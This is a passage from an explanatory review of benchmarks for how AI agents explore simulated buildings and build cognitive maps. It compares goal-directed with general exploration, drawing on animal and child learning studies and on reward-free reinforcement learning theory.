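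The researchers also point to the difference between how accurately a model places an object at first sight and how accurate its final map is. GPT-5.2's position score with images falls from 72.4 to 42.0. Overwriting can't be the only cause, because the final score drops for every object the model never found, while the first score covers only objects in view. The model also has to know where it is standing to place an object on the full map, and GPT-5.2 scored 64.7 for tracking its own position. Gemini explored more thoroughly and lost only six points. In text, both models made positions worse in about a third of the checks but still ended with good maps, so many of these changes must have been small.

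La Malfa, Alon and colleagues (2026) used newer models in *Explore, Map, Remember, Decide* and distinguished objects the agent forgot from objects it never noticed. Their agent explores a simulated building of four to six rooms during an evacuation alarm and chooses the safest room in which to gather people, a goal that calls for looking at everything. Every ten steps, the researchers copied the conversation, asked for the full map in the copy, and then discarded the copy so that the request wouldn't influence the exploration. They counted an object as forgotten if an earlier map showed it correctly but the last one omitted or misplaced it.

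Claude Sonnet 5.5 correctly recorded 55% of the objects it saw and still had 76% of those at the end. Of every 100 objects, it therefore failed to record 45 correctly and later forgot about 13 more. GPT-6 Sol kept 85% of what it recorded, and Gemini 4 Argon kept 97%. Forgetting was worse in larger buildings. The researchers ran Sonnet and Sol with reasoning switched off, which may have lowered their scores, but Gemini's result shows that a 2026 model can keep a map almost intact for a whole run.

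### How far to trust the maps

A map that a model writes down is only a report of what it knows, and *Theory of Space* tested that report in three ways.

The researchers first gave the models the true map before asking the questions. Scores rose to about 95%, both in text and with images, so the map format can hold enough information to answer nearly all the questions. They then had the models write out their own maps before answering, and scores fell slightly. Writing down a complete copy of what the model knew shouldn't have lowered its score, so the researchers conclude that some of the model's knowledge is lost when it writes the map.

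Last, they measured how well the accuracy of a model's map predicted its score on the questions, using the Pearson correlation, which is 0 when two quantities are unrelated and 1 when they rise and fall in exact proportion. In text, the correlation was 0.42 for GPT-5.2 and 0.47 for Gemini. With images, it was 0.57 and 0.65. Squaring these figures shows that map accuracy accounts for between about 18% and 42% of the variation in scores. Some of that may come from a shared cause, because a model that skips a room will have both a worse map and worse answers. The maps help show where errors begin, but they only weakly predict whether a model will answer well about a particular layout.

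The researchers also tested whether models could identify what they hadn't seen. They showed each model a plan of the rooms without any objects and asked which of the marked points it had not yet observed. The F1 score is high only if the model finds most of the right points and adds few wrong ones. With images, Gemini scored 70.2 and GPT-5.2 scored 53.7. This fits with how the two explored, since a model that can't tell which areas are left is less likely to keep exploring.

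### Moving the furniture

People move things around in a home, so a good map needs updating. After the first exploration, the researchers moved or turned four of the 12 objects. The agent kept its memory of the first visit, explored again, and had to report which objects had changed and how.

To measure whether old beliefs held the new ones back, they defined a score they call belief inertia. For an object's position it is

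$$s = \cos\theta \cdot \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert b^{\text{new}} - b^{\text{old}}\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

where $b^{\text{old}}$ and $b^{\text{new}}$ are the places where the model put the object before and after the second visit. The angle $\theta$ compares two directions from the object's true new position, one towards the old belief and the other towards the new one. If they coincide, the remaining error points back to where the object used to be, and $\cos\theta$ is 1. The second factor shrinks as the model moves the object away from its old place. The width $\sigma$ is the model's typical error on objects that didn't move.

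For example, if a chair moves from 0 to 4 along a line and $\sigma$ is 1, a model that still places it at 0 has an inertia of 1. A model that places it at 1 scores $e^{-0.5} \approx 0.61$, and one that places it near 4 scores about 0. For an object that has turned, inertia is the share of cases in which the model gives the direction the object faced before.

| | GPT-5.2, images | Gemini 3 Pro, images | GPT-5.2, text | Gemini 3 Pro, text |
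|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moved objects identified (F1) | 68.0 | 82.5 | 98.4 | 98.8 |
| Turned objects identified (F1) | 14.3 | 23.9 | 97.9 | 98.7 |
| Inertia in position | 34.7 | 14.4 | 12.5 | 5.7 |
| Inertia in facing | 68.9 | 51.1 | 5.5 | 7.9 |
| Steps taken after the last changed object was in view | 6.2 | 3.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |

In text, both models found nearly every change and stopped soon afterwards. With images, they missed many changes, particularly objects that had been rotated, and kept exploring after the last changed object had come into view. In its summary, the Stanford AI Lab takes GPT-5.2's 68.9% as a sign that agents often fail to overwrite their first memory even when they can see the new arrangement.

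Poor perception would produce a similar figure. GPT-5.2's first maps had the right facing for only about 20% of objects, while guessing at random among four directions would be right about 25% of the time. If a model can't see which way a chair faces and makes the same guess on both visits, it is scored as keeping an old belief. Liao (2026) argues more generally in *SpaMEM* that researchers often blame memory for failures that begin in perception.

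The scores for position are better evidence, because the models could see positions fairly well. GPT-5.2's new beliefs leaned towards the objects' old positions, more so with images than with text, but the effect on accuracy seems to have been small. With images, its position score for the changed objects was 42.9 after the second visit, against 42.0 for all the objects on its first map. Gemini's scores were 63.1 and 62.5. One might have expected a second look to improve the scores more.

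### Limits of the benchmark, and newer models

The layouts are much simpler than those of real homes. Objects sit on grid squares and face one of four ways, no type of object appears twice, and the rooms never form a loop. This makes the map easier to build. But knowledge that helps people in a real house, such as the fact that kitchens have stoves, is of little use here.

The 20-step limit is generous for an efficient explorer, since Scout needs nine, but it still affected some models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 19.6 steps with images, so most of its runs must have reached the limit, and it might have scored higher with more steps. Scout's record is also more complete and tidier than a model's own. Some of the gap between the two conditions may come from having to read a long, repetitive history, and the comparison doesn't separate this effect from that of missing evidence.

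The models also date from late 2025, and the *Theory of Space* project page lists no newer ones. Two benchmarks from autumn 2026 are the closest substitutes.

*SpatialScout* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tests how well agents map a place without a question. It places models in 80 simulated indoor scenes, gives them a list of 35 or 40 objects, and asks for the 3D coordinates of each object's centre. The agent moves a camera and can take up to 100 pictures. It always has the camera's exact position and can use a tool that calculates a point's location from two or more pictures of it. The main score is the overlap between two boxes the size of the object, one at the predicted centre and one at the true centre, calculated as the volume they share divided by the total volume they cover.

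Claude Opus 5.5 did best, with a mean overlap of 41.7%, and GPT-6 Astra scored 33.2%. These scores make the maps look worse than they are, because small position errors reduce overlap sharply. A cube 30 centimetres wide that is 7 centimetres out of place along one side has an overlap of $23/37$, or 62%, and a cube 10 centimetres wide with the same error has an overlap of only 18%. Astra's median error on the objects it placed was 7 centimetres, which would be good enough for most household errands.

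Models also lost points for objects they left out, which count as zero. Opus averaged 46.7% on the objects it did place, which implies that it left out about one in ten. Zhang and colleagues examined 40 runs by four models and judged six successful. In 26 of the other 34, the agent had not covered all the objects, and in 13 of those it stopped with at least ten rounds left. GPT-5.2 also tended to stop early in *Theory of Space*.

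The second benchmark, *Seeking in Space* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026), also compares a model's own exploration with a better route, but its agents know the questions from the start. It sets 994 questions in scans of real rooms. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 74.0 when it explored for itself and 85.6 when it received the ideal views, taken along the shortest route past the evidence. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 68.7 and 89.7. Human annotators who answered from the ideal views scored 82.5, so the best models now match people at interpreting the views but lose points when they have to collect them.

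Part of that loss comes from how the test works. An exploring agent keeps only its first image and the eight most recent ones, while a model given the ideal route sees all of it at once. When Liu and colleagues asked for a cognitive map, GPT-6.1 Terra correctly placed 91.4% of the objects whose images it still had and 14.6% of those whose images had been dropped. Opus depended much less on still having the images. Its score on questions whose evidence it had seen fell only from 87.2 to 83.2 without them.

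### People who choose their own path

*Theory of Space* motivates its benchmark with studies of people and other animals. It says that actively exploring a space gives a much better understanding of it than passively receiving the same observations. It cites a 1963 study by Richard Held and Alan Hein on how movement shapes vision, and two papers on human navigation by Elizabeth Chrastil and William Warren, from 2012 and 2013.

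*Impact of Learning Methods on Spatial Knowledge Acquisition* divides active learning into a cognitive side, which includes choosing a route, directing attention and manipulating spatial information in the mind, and a physical side, which includes controlling one's movements and sensing them through the muscles and inner ear. One of the earliest proposals in this field was that bus drivers and their passengers acquire spatial knowledge differently. They see much the same streets, but only the driver steers and has to think about the route.

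Choosing their own path can help people learn a place, but a model in *Theory of Space* has only the cognitive part of this advantage. It decides where to go and what to look at, but it has no bodily sense of turning. If much of the human benefit comes from the body, there is no reason to expect the same benefit in a model that moves by issuing commands.

The researchers' claim about people concerns active and passive learners who receive the same observations, so any difference must come from having made the choices. In *Theory of Space*, however, the scripted record contains different and usually better observations than the model's own. Models do worse when they explore mostly because they choose poor views, which doesn't contradict the claim. A closer comparison would replay one model's exploration to a second copy of the same model and compare their answers. The three people in the benchmark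 answered only after exploring for themselves, so their scores don't measure how much they gained from choosing where to go.

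## Does goal-directed exploration confuse searching with answering, and leave brittle knowledge?

*Theory of Space* makes its case against EQA and similar tests in one sentence of its related-work section. It argues that task-driven exploration "conflates the efficiency of environmental exploration with downstream task performance" and often produces "brittle spatial representations that lack generalizability". The criticism is aimed at benchmarks including EQA v1, IQA, OpenEQA and HM-EQA.

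The question contains two claims, one about measurement and one about learning. The first is that a single score mixes an agent's skill at searching with its skill at answering. The second is that what an agent learns about a building while looking for one thing is of little use for anything else. Either claim could be true without the other. For example, an experimenter could score searching and answering separately and still have an agent that knows nothing about the rooms it skipped.

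### Two agents with the same score

Suppose two agents each answer 100 questions. The first always gets the evidence into view but misreads it half the time. The second gets the evidence into view only half the time but never misreads it. If neither gets any answers right by luck, both score 50%.

The finder needs a better image model, while the reader needs a better route planner. A researcher who saw only the 50% score could spend a year improving the wrong component.

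The score has three parts:

$$\text{accuracy} = f\,r + (1-f)\,g$$

Here $f$ is the share of episodes in which the evidence comes into view, $r$ is the agent's accuracy in those episodes, and $g$ is its accuracy in the others, where it can only guess. The third row of the table sets $g$ to 35%, which is close to the blind score on OpenEQA.

| | Finder | Reader |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence came into view ($f$) | 100% | 50% |
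| Final score if guesses always fail | 50% | 50% |
| Final score if 35% of guesses succeed | 50% | 67.5% |
| Score with the right views supplied | 50% | 100% |

Either recording $f$ or running oracle replay is enough to tell the two agents apart. In the oracle replay control, Garg and colleagues gave their model the views from a reference route, so it could interpret them without having to search for them.

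The third row supports a stronger measurement claim than *Theory of Space* makes. When guessing sometimes works, the single score not only hides the difference between the agents but favours the one that searches badly, because that agent guesses in the episodes where it found nothing, while the better searcher trusts its own misreading. A blind baseline gives an estimate of $g$, and we can then calculate $r$ from $g$, $f$ and the final score.

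Measuring $f$ is easy when a question has one target object and a simulator logs what the camera sees. It is much harder for a question like how to cool down a room, where a window, a fan or a thermostat might each be enough evidence.

### Researchers already report navigation separately

Defenders of EQA can reply that its researchers have published separate navigation scores from the start. In 2017, Das and colleagues listed navigation scores beside answer scores in a table, which showed that the best agent barely moved towards the target on its longest runs. Later researchers added controls, such as removing the images or supplying the shortest path. On this view, the problem is the headline score that other people copy into leaderboards.

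The reply works well for EQA v1 and less well for OpenEQA. OpenEQA reports correctness and efficiency, but neither score shows whether an agent that answered wrongly missed the evidence or misread it.

Even separate averages for finding the evidence and answering correctly don't show whether an agent's right answers came in the episodes where it reached the evidence. Researchers can easily fix this by sorting the episodes into four groups (found and right, found and wrong, not found and right, not found and wrong) and publishing the four counts.

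*Theory of Space* has the same problem in its main result. When a model explores for itself, its score reflects both what it chose to look at and how well it reasoned about what it saw, even though it had no question while exploring. The researchers need the scripted explorer's record to separate the two, just as Garg and colleagues needed oracle replay. The mixing therefore comes from scoring only the end of the process, and withholding the question during exploration doesn't prevent it.

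General exploration has the advantage of being easier to score. *Theory of Space* can score an agent's observations by information gain, without asking it any questions, because every object counts equally. The same measure would be unfair to an EQA agent, because a good agent asked about the stove ignores the bedrooms and would get a low coverage score. Its search has to be scored against the evidence for each question, so someone has to mark where that evidence is.

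No control fully separates failures of search from failures of recognition. An agent looking for a chair will stop in front of a stool if it mistakes the stool for the chair. Because the chair never came into view, the episode is logged as a failed search, although the cause was a recognition error. Agents that explore without a question make the same kind of mistake when they stop early because they wrongly believe they have seen everything.

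### The study behind the learning claim

*Theory of Space* cites a single source for the learning claim, *The Double-edged Sword of Pedagogy* (Bonawitz, Shafto and colleagues, 2011), which studied how preschool children play with a toy after an adult has shown them part of what it does.

They built the toy from coloured plastic pipes and gave it four hidden functions. Pulling a yellow tube made a squeak, a button inside a blue tube turned on a light, a small pad played notes, and a pair of black tubes held mirrors that reversed the viewer's face. The first experiment had 85 children, aged four to six, at a science museum. Each saw one of four introductions:

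- *Taught* (25 children): the adult said "I'm going to show you how my toy works" and made it squeak twice.
- *Interrupted* (20): the adult did the same, then said she had forgotten something and had to go.
- *Accidental* (20): the adult said she had just found the toy, and made it squeak as if by accident.
- *No demonstration* (20): the adult only looked at the toy.

In every group, the adult then invited the child to play and "see if you can figure out how this toy works". These are the averages:

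| | Taught | Interrupted | Accidental | No demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time spent playing, in seconds | 119 | 180 | 133 | 206 |
| Different actions tried | 4.00 | 5.30 | 5.90 | 6.15 |
| Share of playtime on the squeaker | 68% | 53% | 38% | – |
| Other functions found, out of 3 | 0.72 | 1.30 | 1.20 | 1.15 |

The taught children found about 60% as many of the other functions as the rest did. They also tried fewer actions in the first minute, so stopping sooner doesn't fully explain the difference.

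Bonawitz and colleagues explain this as a sensible inference about the teacher. Suppose a child thinks it equally likely that the toy has one function or two. An adult who knows the toy and wants to explain it would nearly always show both if there were two. Say that she would show only one of the two 10% of the time. After seeing one function, the child should believe that it is the only one with probability

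$$\frac{0.5 \times 1}{0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.1} \approx 0.91$$

The adult is equally likely to set off the squeak by accident with either kind of toy, so an accidental squeak leaves the child's belief at 50%, and the child has good reason to keep trying things.

A second experiment, with 64 children, tested this explanation. On average, children who received the lesson themselves found 0.50 of the three other functions, and those who overheard the adult teaching another child found 0.75. Children who saw the adult teach a grown-up found 1.31, and those who watched her squeak the toy for her own pleasure found 1.00. All of them saw the same squeak, but the belief that someone had selected the demonstration for a learner like them narrowed their play.

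### How far the toy is from a house

The study by Bonawitz and colleagues is poor support for a claim about EQA agents because it varied the teaching, not the children's goals. All the children got the same open invitation to work out the toy.

The study's explanation doesn't apply to questions either. It depends on a teacher who knows the whole toy and chooses what to show. A person who asks a robot what colour the car is doesn't know the answer, and the question gives the robot no reason to think that the rest of the house is empty. By the study's logic, an EQA agent resembles the children who saw the squeak by accident, and those children explored widely.

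Bonawitz and colleagues also measured a different outcome, which was how much children discovered in one session of play with an object on a table. They didn't test later whether what the children had learned was reliable or helped with a new problem, so the study doesn't measure brittleness. They say that whether the drawbacks of teaching outweigh its benefits depends on how much the teacher knows and what the learner would find alone.

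Even for preschoolers, the effect has limits. In *Pedagogy Does Not Necessarily Constrain Exploration*, children played with another new toy that had four functions. Teaching-style instructions made them spend longer on the target function, but they tried fewer actions and found fewer functions only when the instructions came with a demonstration.

The *Theory of Space* experiments measure how much models learn when they explore without a question. Neither the main text nor the appendix reports a run in which the agent explores with a question to answer, so the experiments can't show whether models would have learned less that way.

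Brittle knowledge is different from incomplete knowledge. An agent that finds the car and stops has incomplete knowledge, because it knows nothing about the bedrooms it never entered. Its knowledge is also brittle if it walked through the kitchen on its way to the car but can't say afterwards whether the kitchen had a kettle. Neither fault matters in the usual EQA procedure, because the experimenter wipes the agent's memory after each answer.

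A third possible meaning is that an agent trained by reward on one kind of task may pick up habits of movement that fail on another. *Theory of Space* makes a similar criticism of EXCALIBUR, a 2023 benchmark that also includes exploration without a task. It says that EXCALIBUR's reinforcement training can leak information about the goals and store the map implicitly in the agent's network. The models tested in *Theory of Space* are not trained in the test environments, so this concern doesn't apply to them.

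### Rats that learned a maze before they needed it

Psychologists have much older evidence that animals can learn a place without a goal. In an experiment published in 1930, Edward Tolman and C. H. Honzik put three groups of rats in a maze every day for more than two weeks. One group always found food at the end, another never did, and the third found it only from the eleventh day on.

Until food appeared, the third group had wandered much like the rats that never got any. A day later, the third group ran the maze as well as the rats that had always been fed, and by some accounts better. They had evidently learned the layout during the ten days when it was of no use to them. Tolman called this latent learning.

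John Seward found something similar in 1949 using a simpler, T-shaped maze with one white arm and one black arm. One group of rats had 30 minutes to explore it without food. When he later put food in one arm, these rats learned to go there much faster than rats that had never explored the maze.

These results support the idea that knowledge gathered without a goal can serve a goal that appears later. They provide much less evidence about whether exploring with a goal leaves brittle knowledge. Testing that would require moving the food to a new place and comparing how the groups coped, which Tolman and Honzik didn't do.

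Two later experiments do bear on that, and they suggest the opposite. In 1952, A. W. Bendig trained rats that weren't hungry to escape from water through a T-shaped maze that also contained food. When he tested them hungry, those that had been through the maze more often learned the food's location faster. In 1954, Harold Stevenson had children search a series of objects for a key and then tested what they knew about the other objects. They found an object faster if they had come across it while looking for the key, and older children benefited more. The rats and the children both learned things unrelated to the goal they were pursuing.

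*Behaviorism, latent learning, and cognitive maps* reviews 48 introductory psychology textbooks published between 1948 and 2004. One persistent error it identifies is the claim that latent-learning experiments with rats prove unequivocally that learning needs no reinforcement. Leaving the maze may itself have been a reward, and the rats given no food there did improve a little.

Evidence that rats could use their knowledge flexibly would have been a stronger result. Tolman, Ritchie and Kalish reported in 1946 that when they blocked a familiar route and opened several new ones, rats took a shortcut towards the food. Kim reports in *A historical examination of the evidence for cognitive maps* that several later studies failed to reproduce this. The meaning of "cognitive map" is also disputed. *Theory of Space* cites Tolman's 1948 article "Cognitive Maps in Rats and Men" for the term, but Delmore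 (2025) argues in *Re-Charting Tolman's Cognitive Maps* that reading the article through later psychology badly distorts what Tolman meant.

### What it costs not to know the goal

The learning claim has its firmest support in reinforcement learning theory. In *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues (2020) worked out how much experience an agent needs if it learns its goal only after exploring.

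Their agent moves among $S$ states by choosing from $A$ actions, and an episode lasts $H$ steps. It doesn't know in advance how likely each action is to lead to each state. During exploration it gets no rewards. Then it receives a reward function, which says how much each action in each state is worth, and has to find a plan whose average total reward is within $\epsilon$ of the best possible, without taking another step. They compare the number of episodes this requires with the known figure for an agent that has the reward function from the start:

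| When the agent learns the goal | Episodes needed |
|---|---|
| Before exploring | about $SAH^2/\epsilon^2$ |
| After exploring, for any goal at all | at least about $S^2AH^2/\epsilon^2$, and at most about $S^2AH^5/\epsilon^2$ |

These expressions leave out constants and logarithmic terms. The important difference is the extra factor of $S$. In an environment with 400 states, preparing for any goal can take several hundred times as much experience as reaching one known goal.

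A simplified version of the proof shows where the factor comes from. In it, an agent faces two doors, each of which leads at random to one of 100 rooms, with slightly different odds for each door. If the agent knows every room's reward from the start, it needs to learn only one number per door, the average reward. If it is told the rewards only after exploring, it has to know the odds of reaching each room through each door, because any room might matter.

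The same result supports a precise form of the learning claim. An agent that explores for one known goal and stops when it has enough data collects far fewer episodes than the lower bound for an arbitrary goal, so in the worst case there must be other goals that its data can't serve. Jin and colleagues point out that rerunning an ordinary goal-directed algorithm for every new reward function means collecting new data each time, while their dataset works for any number of reward functions.

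The way their agent explores is instructive:

1. For each state and each step of the episode, it pretends that being there at that moment is the only thing that earns a reward, and uses an existing algorithm to learn how to get there.
2. It picks at random among all the behaviours it has learned in this way, runs them, and records what happens.
3. It counts the recorded moves to estimate how likely each action is to lead to each state.
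4. When the real reward function arrives, it plans with these estimates.

It ignores states that even the best plan would rarely reach, since they can't affect the total reward much. So general exploration here consists of many goal-directed trips, and it is general because the agent chooses the destinations to cover the environment.

The factor of $S$ applies to an agent that must be ready for every conceivable goal. Preparing for a limited set of goals fixed in advance takes fewer episodes, a possibility Jin and colleagues had left open. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reward-free Reinforcement Learning* (2020) cites an algorithm that prepares for $N$ goals in about $H^3SA\log N\log(1/\delta)/\epsilon^2$ episodes, where $\delta$ is the permitted chance of failure. The extra factor of $S$ is gone, and going from ten goals to 1,000 only triples the number of episodes. The questions people ask about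 their homes are closer to a long list of fixed goals than to every goal imaginable.

Structure in the environment also reduces the extra exploration an agent needs when it doesn't know its goal. Wagenmaker, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Reward-Free RL is No Harder Than Reward-Aware RL*, studied environments in which $d$ numbers describe each action in each state, so experience in one state helps the agent learn about others. The amount of exploration needed grows with $d^2$ whether or not the agent knows its goal while it explores. The two bounds still depend differently on $H$, but the extra exploration no longer grows with the size of the environment.

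These formulas don't predict how many steps a robot needs in a particular house, because they count repeated attempts in a world where the same action can have different results. In most EQA simulators, a step forward does nearly the same thing every time, and one glance can show a dozen objects. Only the qualitative comparison carries over, which is that preparing for unknown goals takes more exploration than reaching one known goal, but the agent only has to do it once.

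### When mapping a house pays

Suppose mapping a house takes an agent 60 steps, after which it can answer any question from memory. Searching for the answer to one question takes 15 steps, and the agent forgets everything afterwards. After four questions, both approaches have used 60 steps. From the fifth question on, mapping takes fewer steps in total, and after ten questions it has used 60 steps while searching has used 150.

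More generally, if mapping costs $M$ steps, a search costs $s$, and a question costs $r$ steps even with a map, mapping pays when the number of questions exceeds

$$n = \frac{M}{s-r}$$

The answer is sensitive to the assumptions:

| What happens in the house | When mapping catches up |
|---|---|
| The map answers every question without further walking | After 4 questions |
| The agent still walks 5 steps per question to check | After 6 questions |
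| The searching agent remembers what it saw, so each search takes 3 steps fewer than the last | Never, as its searches total 45 steps |
| Someone rearranges the house after every 3 questions, which makes the old map useless | Never, as 3 searches cost 45 steps and a new map costs 60 |

The learning claim matters most in the third row. If goal-directed exploration leaves brittle knowledge, the fifth search takes as much effort as the first, and mapping soon becomes the better choice. If the agent remembers what it passes, as Stevenson's children did, it builds a map while answering questions, and a separate tour may never be worthwhile.

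Some users need the agent to go straight to the answer. Someone who has left for the airport and only wants to know whether the stove is off would rather have the answer after 15 steps than after 60. For that person, a benchmark that rewards short paths measures the right thing, and an agent that surveyed the bedrooms first would be less useful, even if it ended up with a better map.

A robot that stays in one house could map it at night, when nobody is waiting for an answer. The map would help it find the stove, but the robot would still have to go and check whether the stove is on now. A robot sent into an unfamiliar building to answer one urgent question can't map the building beforehand.

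## What do experiments comparing goal-directed and general exploration find?

To test directly whether goal-directed exploration leaves brittle knowledge, researchers could put two copies of one agent in the same unfamiliar house for the same number of steps, give only one of them a goal, and then ask both about something unrelated to that goal. If the knowledge is brittle, the copy with the goal should do worse, even on questions about rooms that both copies entered.

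Most studies have run only part of this test. Before 2025, researchers trained small neural networks from scratch, usually with rewards, and examined what the networks could do in a new building. Recent studies use pretrained models and vary the agent's route or the form of its memory. Touring a building helps an agent with later goals, but there is little evidence that having a goal harms what it learns along the way. In several of these studies, how the agent stored its observations mattered more than its reason for exploring.

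### A tour before the goal

In *Learning Exploration Policies for Navigation*, Chen, Gupta and Gupta (2019) trained an agent to see as much of a house as possible. They used House3D, the simulator behind EQA v1, with 20 houses for training and 20 others for testing. The agent built a map using its depth camera. At each step it received a reward for newly mapped area, minus a penalty for bumping into things.

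In the test, the agent toured a new house for 1,500 steps without a goal and saved its images and their positions. The researchers then moved it to an arbitrary spot and had it go to a place shown in a picture. The agent found the most similar image it had saved and planned a route on its map. A second agent used the same route planner but had never been in the house, so it had to build its map on the way. The agent that had toured the house took more efficient paths, as measured by success weighted by path length (SPL).

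This shows that a map helps, which is unsurprising. SPL counts only the steps taken after the agent receives its goal, so the 1,500 steps it spent touring the house don't lower its score. A tougher test would have compared it with an agent that had already run ten errands in the house and remembered them.

The agent's training also mixed the two kinds of exploration. Before it trained by reward, it learned to copy 693 walks by paid workers who had been looking for answers to EQA questions. Chen and colleagues ignored the questions and treated the walks as examples of how people explore. Agents that first copied the walks covered more of the house than agents trained by reward alone, so walks made in search of one answer were evidently useful for learning to explore a whole house.

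A simple frontier program covered the most ground when the simulator supplied exact positions, but the trained agent did better once each movement had an error of about 4%.

### Four ways to reward an explorer

An agent without a task still needs some definition of exploring well. Ramakrishnan, Jayaraman and Grauman (2020), in *An Exploration of Embodied Visual Exploration*, compared four definitions, each as a training reward for the same kind of network:

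- *Curiosity*: the agent earns more for observations that it predicted badly.
- *Novelty*: it earns more for standing in places where it has rarely been.
- *Coverage*: it earns more for seeing new parts of the building.
- *Reconstruction*: it earns more for views that help it predict what it would see from elsewhere.

The agents first explored scans of real buildings. They had 200 steps in one collection, whose scenes average about 10 square metres of walkable floor, and 500 steps in another, whose buildings average 516 square metres. They got their tasks only after exploring, and had to walk to a given position, work out where a photograph was taken, and predict what they would see from a given spot.

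In the small scenes, the coverage reward worked best, followed by reconstruction, novelty and curiosity. In the large buildings, agents rewarded for novelty did best, seeing 62% as much area as the best of several explorers that knew the layout in advance. Coverage reached 52%, reconstruction 51% and curiosity 32%, while an untrained frontier program reached 58%.

The coverage reward has a weakness in large buildings. An agent that starts in the middle and explores one half earns nothing for walking back through familiar rooms to reach the other half. Ramakrishnan and colleagues therefore changed the reward at step $t$ to

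$$r_t \propto \frac{1}{|A_t|}\sum_{i \in A_t}\frac{1}{\sqrt{n_i}}$$

where $A_t$ is the set of map squares in view and $n_i$ is the number of times the agent has seen square $i$. A square that the agent sees for the fourth time still earns half as much as a new one, so the walk back pays something.

The new reward helped the agents see more of the large buildings but hardly affected their performance on the later tasks. The SPL for walking to a given position rose from 0.66 to 0.67, even though the researchers had picked routes that an agent would handle badly unless it had explored well.

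The study had no goal-directed agent, so it can't show which kind of exploration is better. It does show that general exploration prepares an agent better for some tasks than for others, depending on what the designer rewarded. In the large buildings, novelty worked best for finding objects, while the frontier program worked best for placing photographs and predicting views.

### Agents that saw everything and remembered little

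*Probing Emergent Semantics in Predictive Agents via Question Answering* (Das, Carnevale and colleagues, 2020) uses questions to examine what an exploring agent knows. The agent moved around an L-shaped room containing objects of up to 50 kinds in ten colours. It earned one point for each object it visited, and could earn the points again once it had visited every object. After 900 steps, a separate network read the agent's memory and answered a question about the room. Training this network did not change the agent, so the questions did not influence what the agent learned to remember.

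The researchers compared a plain explorer with two others that also learned to predict their future views. One, CPC|A, learned to tell its real future views from views of other rooms. The other, SimCore, learned to generate its future views as images. The table shows the percentage of correct answers overall and on four of the nine question types.

| What trained the agent | All types | Shape of the red object | Colour of the chair | Number of blue objects | Colour of the chair near the table |
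|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, as the model saw only the question | 29 | 4 | 10 | 24 | 9 |
| Visiting objects | 31 | 4 | 10 | 38 | 9 |
| Visiting objects and recognising future views | 32 | 6 | 8 | 39 | 10 |
| Visiting objects and generating future views | 60 | 72 | 81 | 57 | 59 |
| Visiting objects and answering the questions | 63 | 96 | 81 | 57 | 72 |

The plain explorer had visited every object more than once, so it had seen the evidence, but it answered about as badly as a model given only the question. A more powerful answering network didn't help, which suggests that the agent's memory didn't hold the answers in a usable form. Even good exploration gave the agent almost no knowledge of the room until the researchers also trained it to remember what it saw.

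The agent in the last row comes closest to having a goal. It didn't know which question was coming, but it had learned in training what kind to expect. It beat the best explorer by only three points overall, doing much better on shapes but worse on whether an object was present (60% against 72%). The researchers didn't test it on kinds of question it hadn't trained for, so the experiment can't show whether its knowledge was more brittle.

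The room was small, and the agent's memory was a fixed-size list of numbers, which can lose details such as the colour of a chair. An agent that saves its images, as 3D-Mem does, can't lose details this way, but it may fail to retrieve the right image.

### Questions before and after the exploration

*EXCALIBUR* (Zhu, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) is a benchmark that includes both kinds of exploration in one run. An agent with a robotic arm explores a computer-generated house for 2,500 steps without a goal. It then answers 20 questions, some of which it can settle only by lifting things, such as whether a pot is lighter than a laptop. Now knowing the questions, it explores the house again and answers them a second time.

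The researchers trained three agents. One earned a reward for seeing new objects and new areas (novelty), another for answering questions correctly, and the third for both. These are their results in generated houses that were not in the training set:

| Agent | Correct after open exploration | Correct after going back | Steps in the second visit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model that saw only the questions | 53.5% | 53.5% | – |
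| Novelty reward | 54.2% | 56.5% | 100 |
| Question reward | 58.5% | 60.2% | 131 |
| Both rewards | 58.7% | 63.1% | 203 |

The agent trained only on novelty barely beat the language model, even though it had explored the house. The agent trained with the question reward scored 4.3 points higher than the novelty agent before either had received any questions about that house.

That lead bears on the objection in *Theory of Space* that EXCALIBUR's training can leak information about the goals. The question reward works like this. After each step $t$, a network tries to answer all the questions $q$ about the house from the agent's memory, and the agent earns

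$$r_t = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{(q,a)\in Q}\Big(\mathbb{I}[\hat a_t(q)=a]-\mathbb{I}[\hat a_{t-1}(q)=a]\Big)$$

where $a$ is the right answer, $\hat a_t(q)$ is the network's answer after step $t$, and $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 if the answers match and 0 if they don't. With 20 questions, a step that turns one wrong answer into a right one earns 0.05.

The agent doesn't read the questions while it explores, but over many training houses it learns from the reward which things the questions tend to be about. It can't learn the answers this way, because the test houses are new. Knowing the usual topics makes this a flawed test of exploration without a goal, though a household robot could reasonably learn what its owner usually asks.

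People gained far more than the agents from knowing the questions. In hand-designed houses, people in virtual-reality headsets answered 63.6% of questions correctly after the open exploration. After exploring for another 759 steps on average with the questions in mind, they answered 87.1% correctly. The best agent in the same houses rose only from 53.5% to 56.3%. When people could watch a video of their own exploration while answering, they scored 81.3% before exploring again. So they had already gathered most of the evidence in the open exploration but had forgotten much of it.

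### Maps from training on goals alone

The strongest evidence against the brittleness claim comes from agents that explored only to reach a goal. In *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023) trained agents that had no cameras and could sense only how far they had moved and turned. Each agent knew its target's position from the start, for example five metres north and two metres west, and earned rewards for getting closer and arriving. In scans of unfamiliar houses, the agents reached 95.1% of their targets, mostly by following walls, and scored 62.9 out of 100 on success weighted by path length (SPL).

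To test whether an agent had learned the layout on its way, the researchers copied its memory into a second agent and sent it from the same start to the same target. The second agent skipped the first one's detours and reached an SPL of 85.0, compared with 62.9 for the first. The copied memory explains only part of this gain, because second agents that started with an empty memory scored about 13 points lower than those with the copied memory, still well above 62.9. The copied memory worked equally well for the trip back from the target to the start.

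The researchers also trained a network to draw a floor plan from the agent's memory, limited to places within 2.5 metres of its route. The plans overlapped with the true ones by 32.5% on average, compared with only 12.5% for plans drawn from the memory of an untrained agent that followed the same route. The trained agents had therefore learned to record the shape of the building without being rewarded for it.

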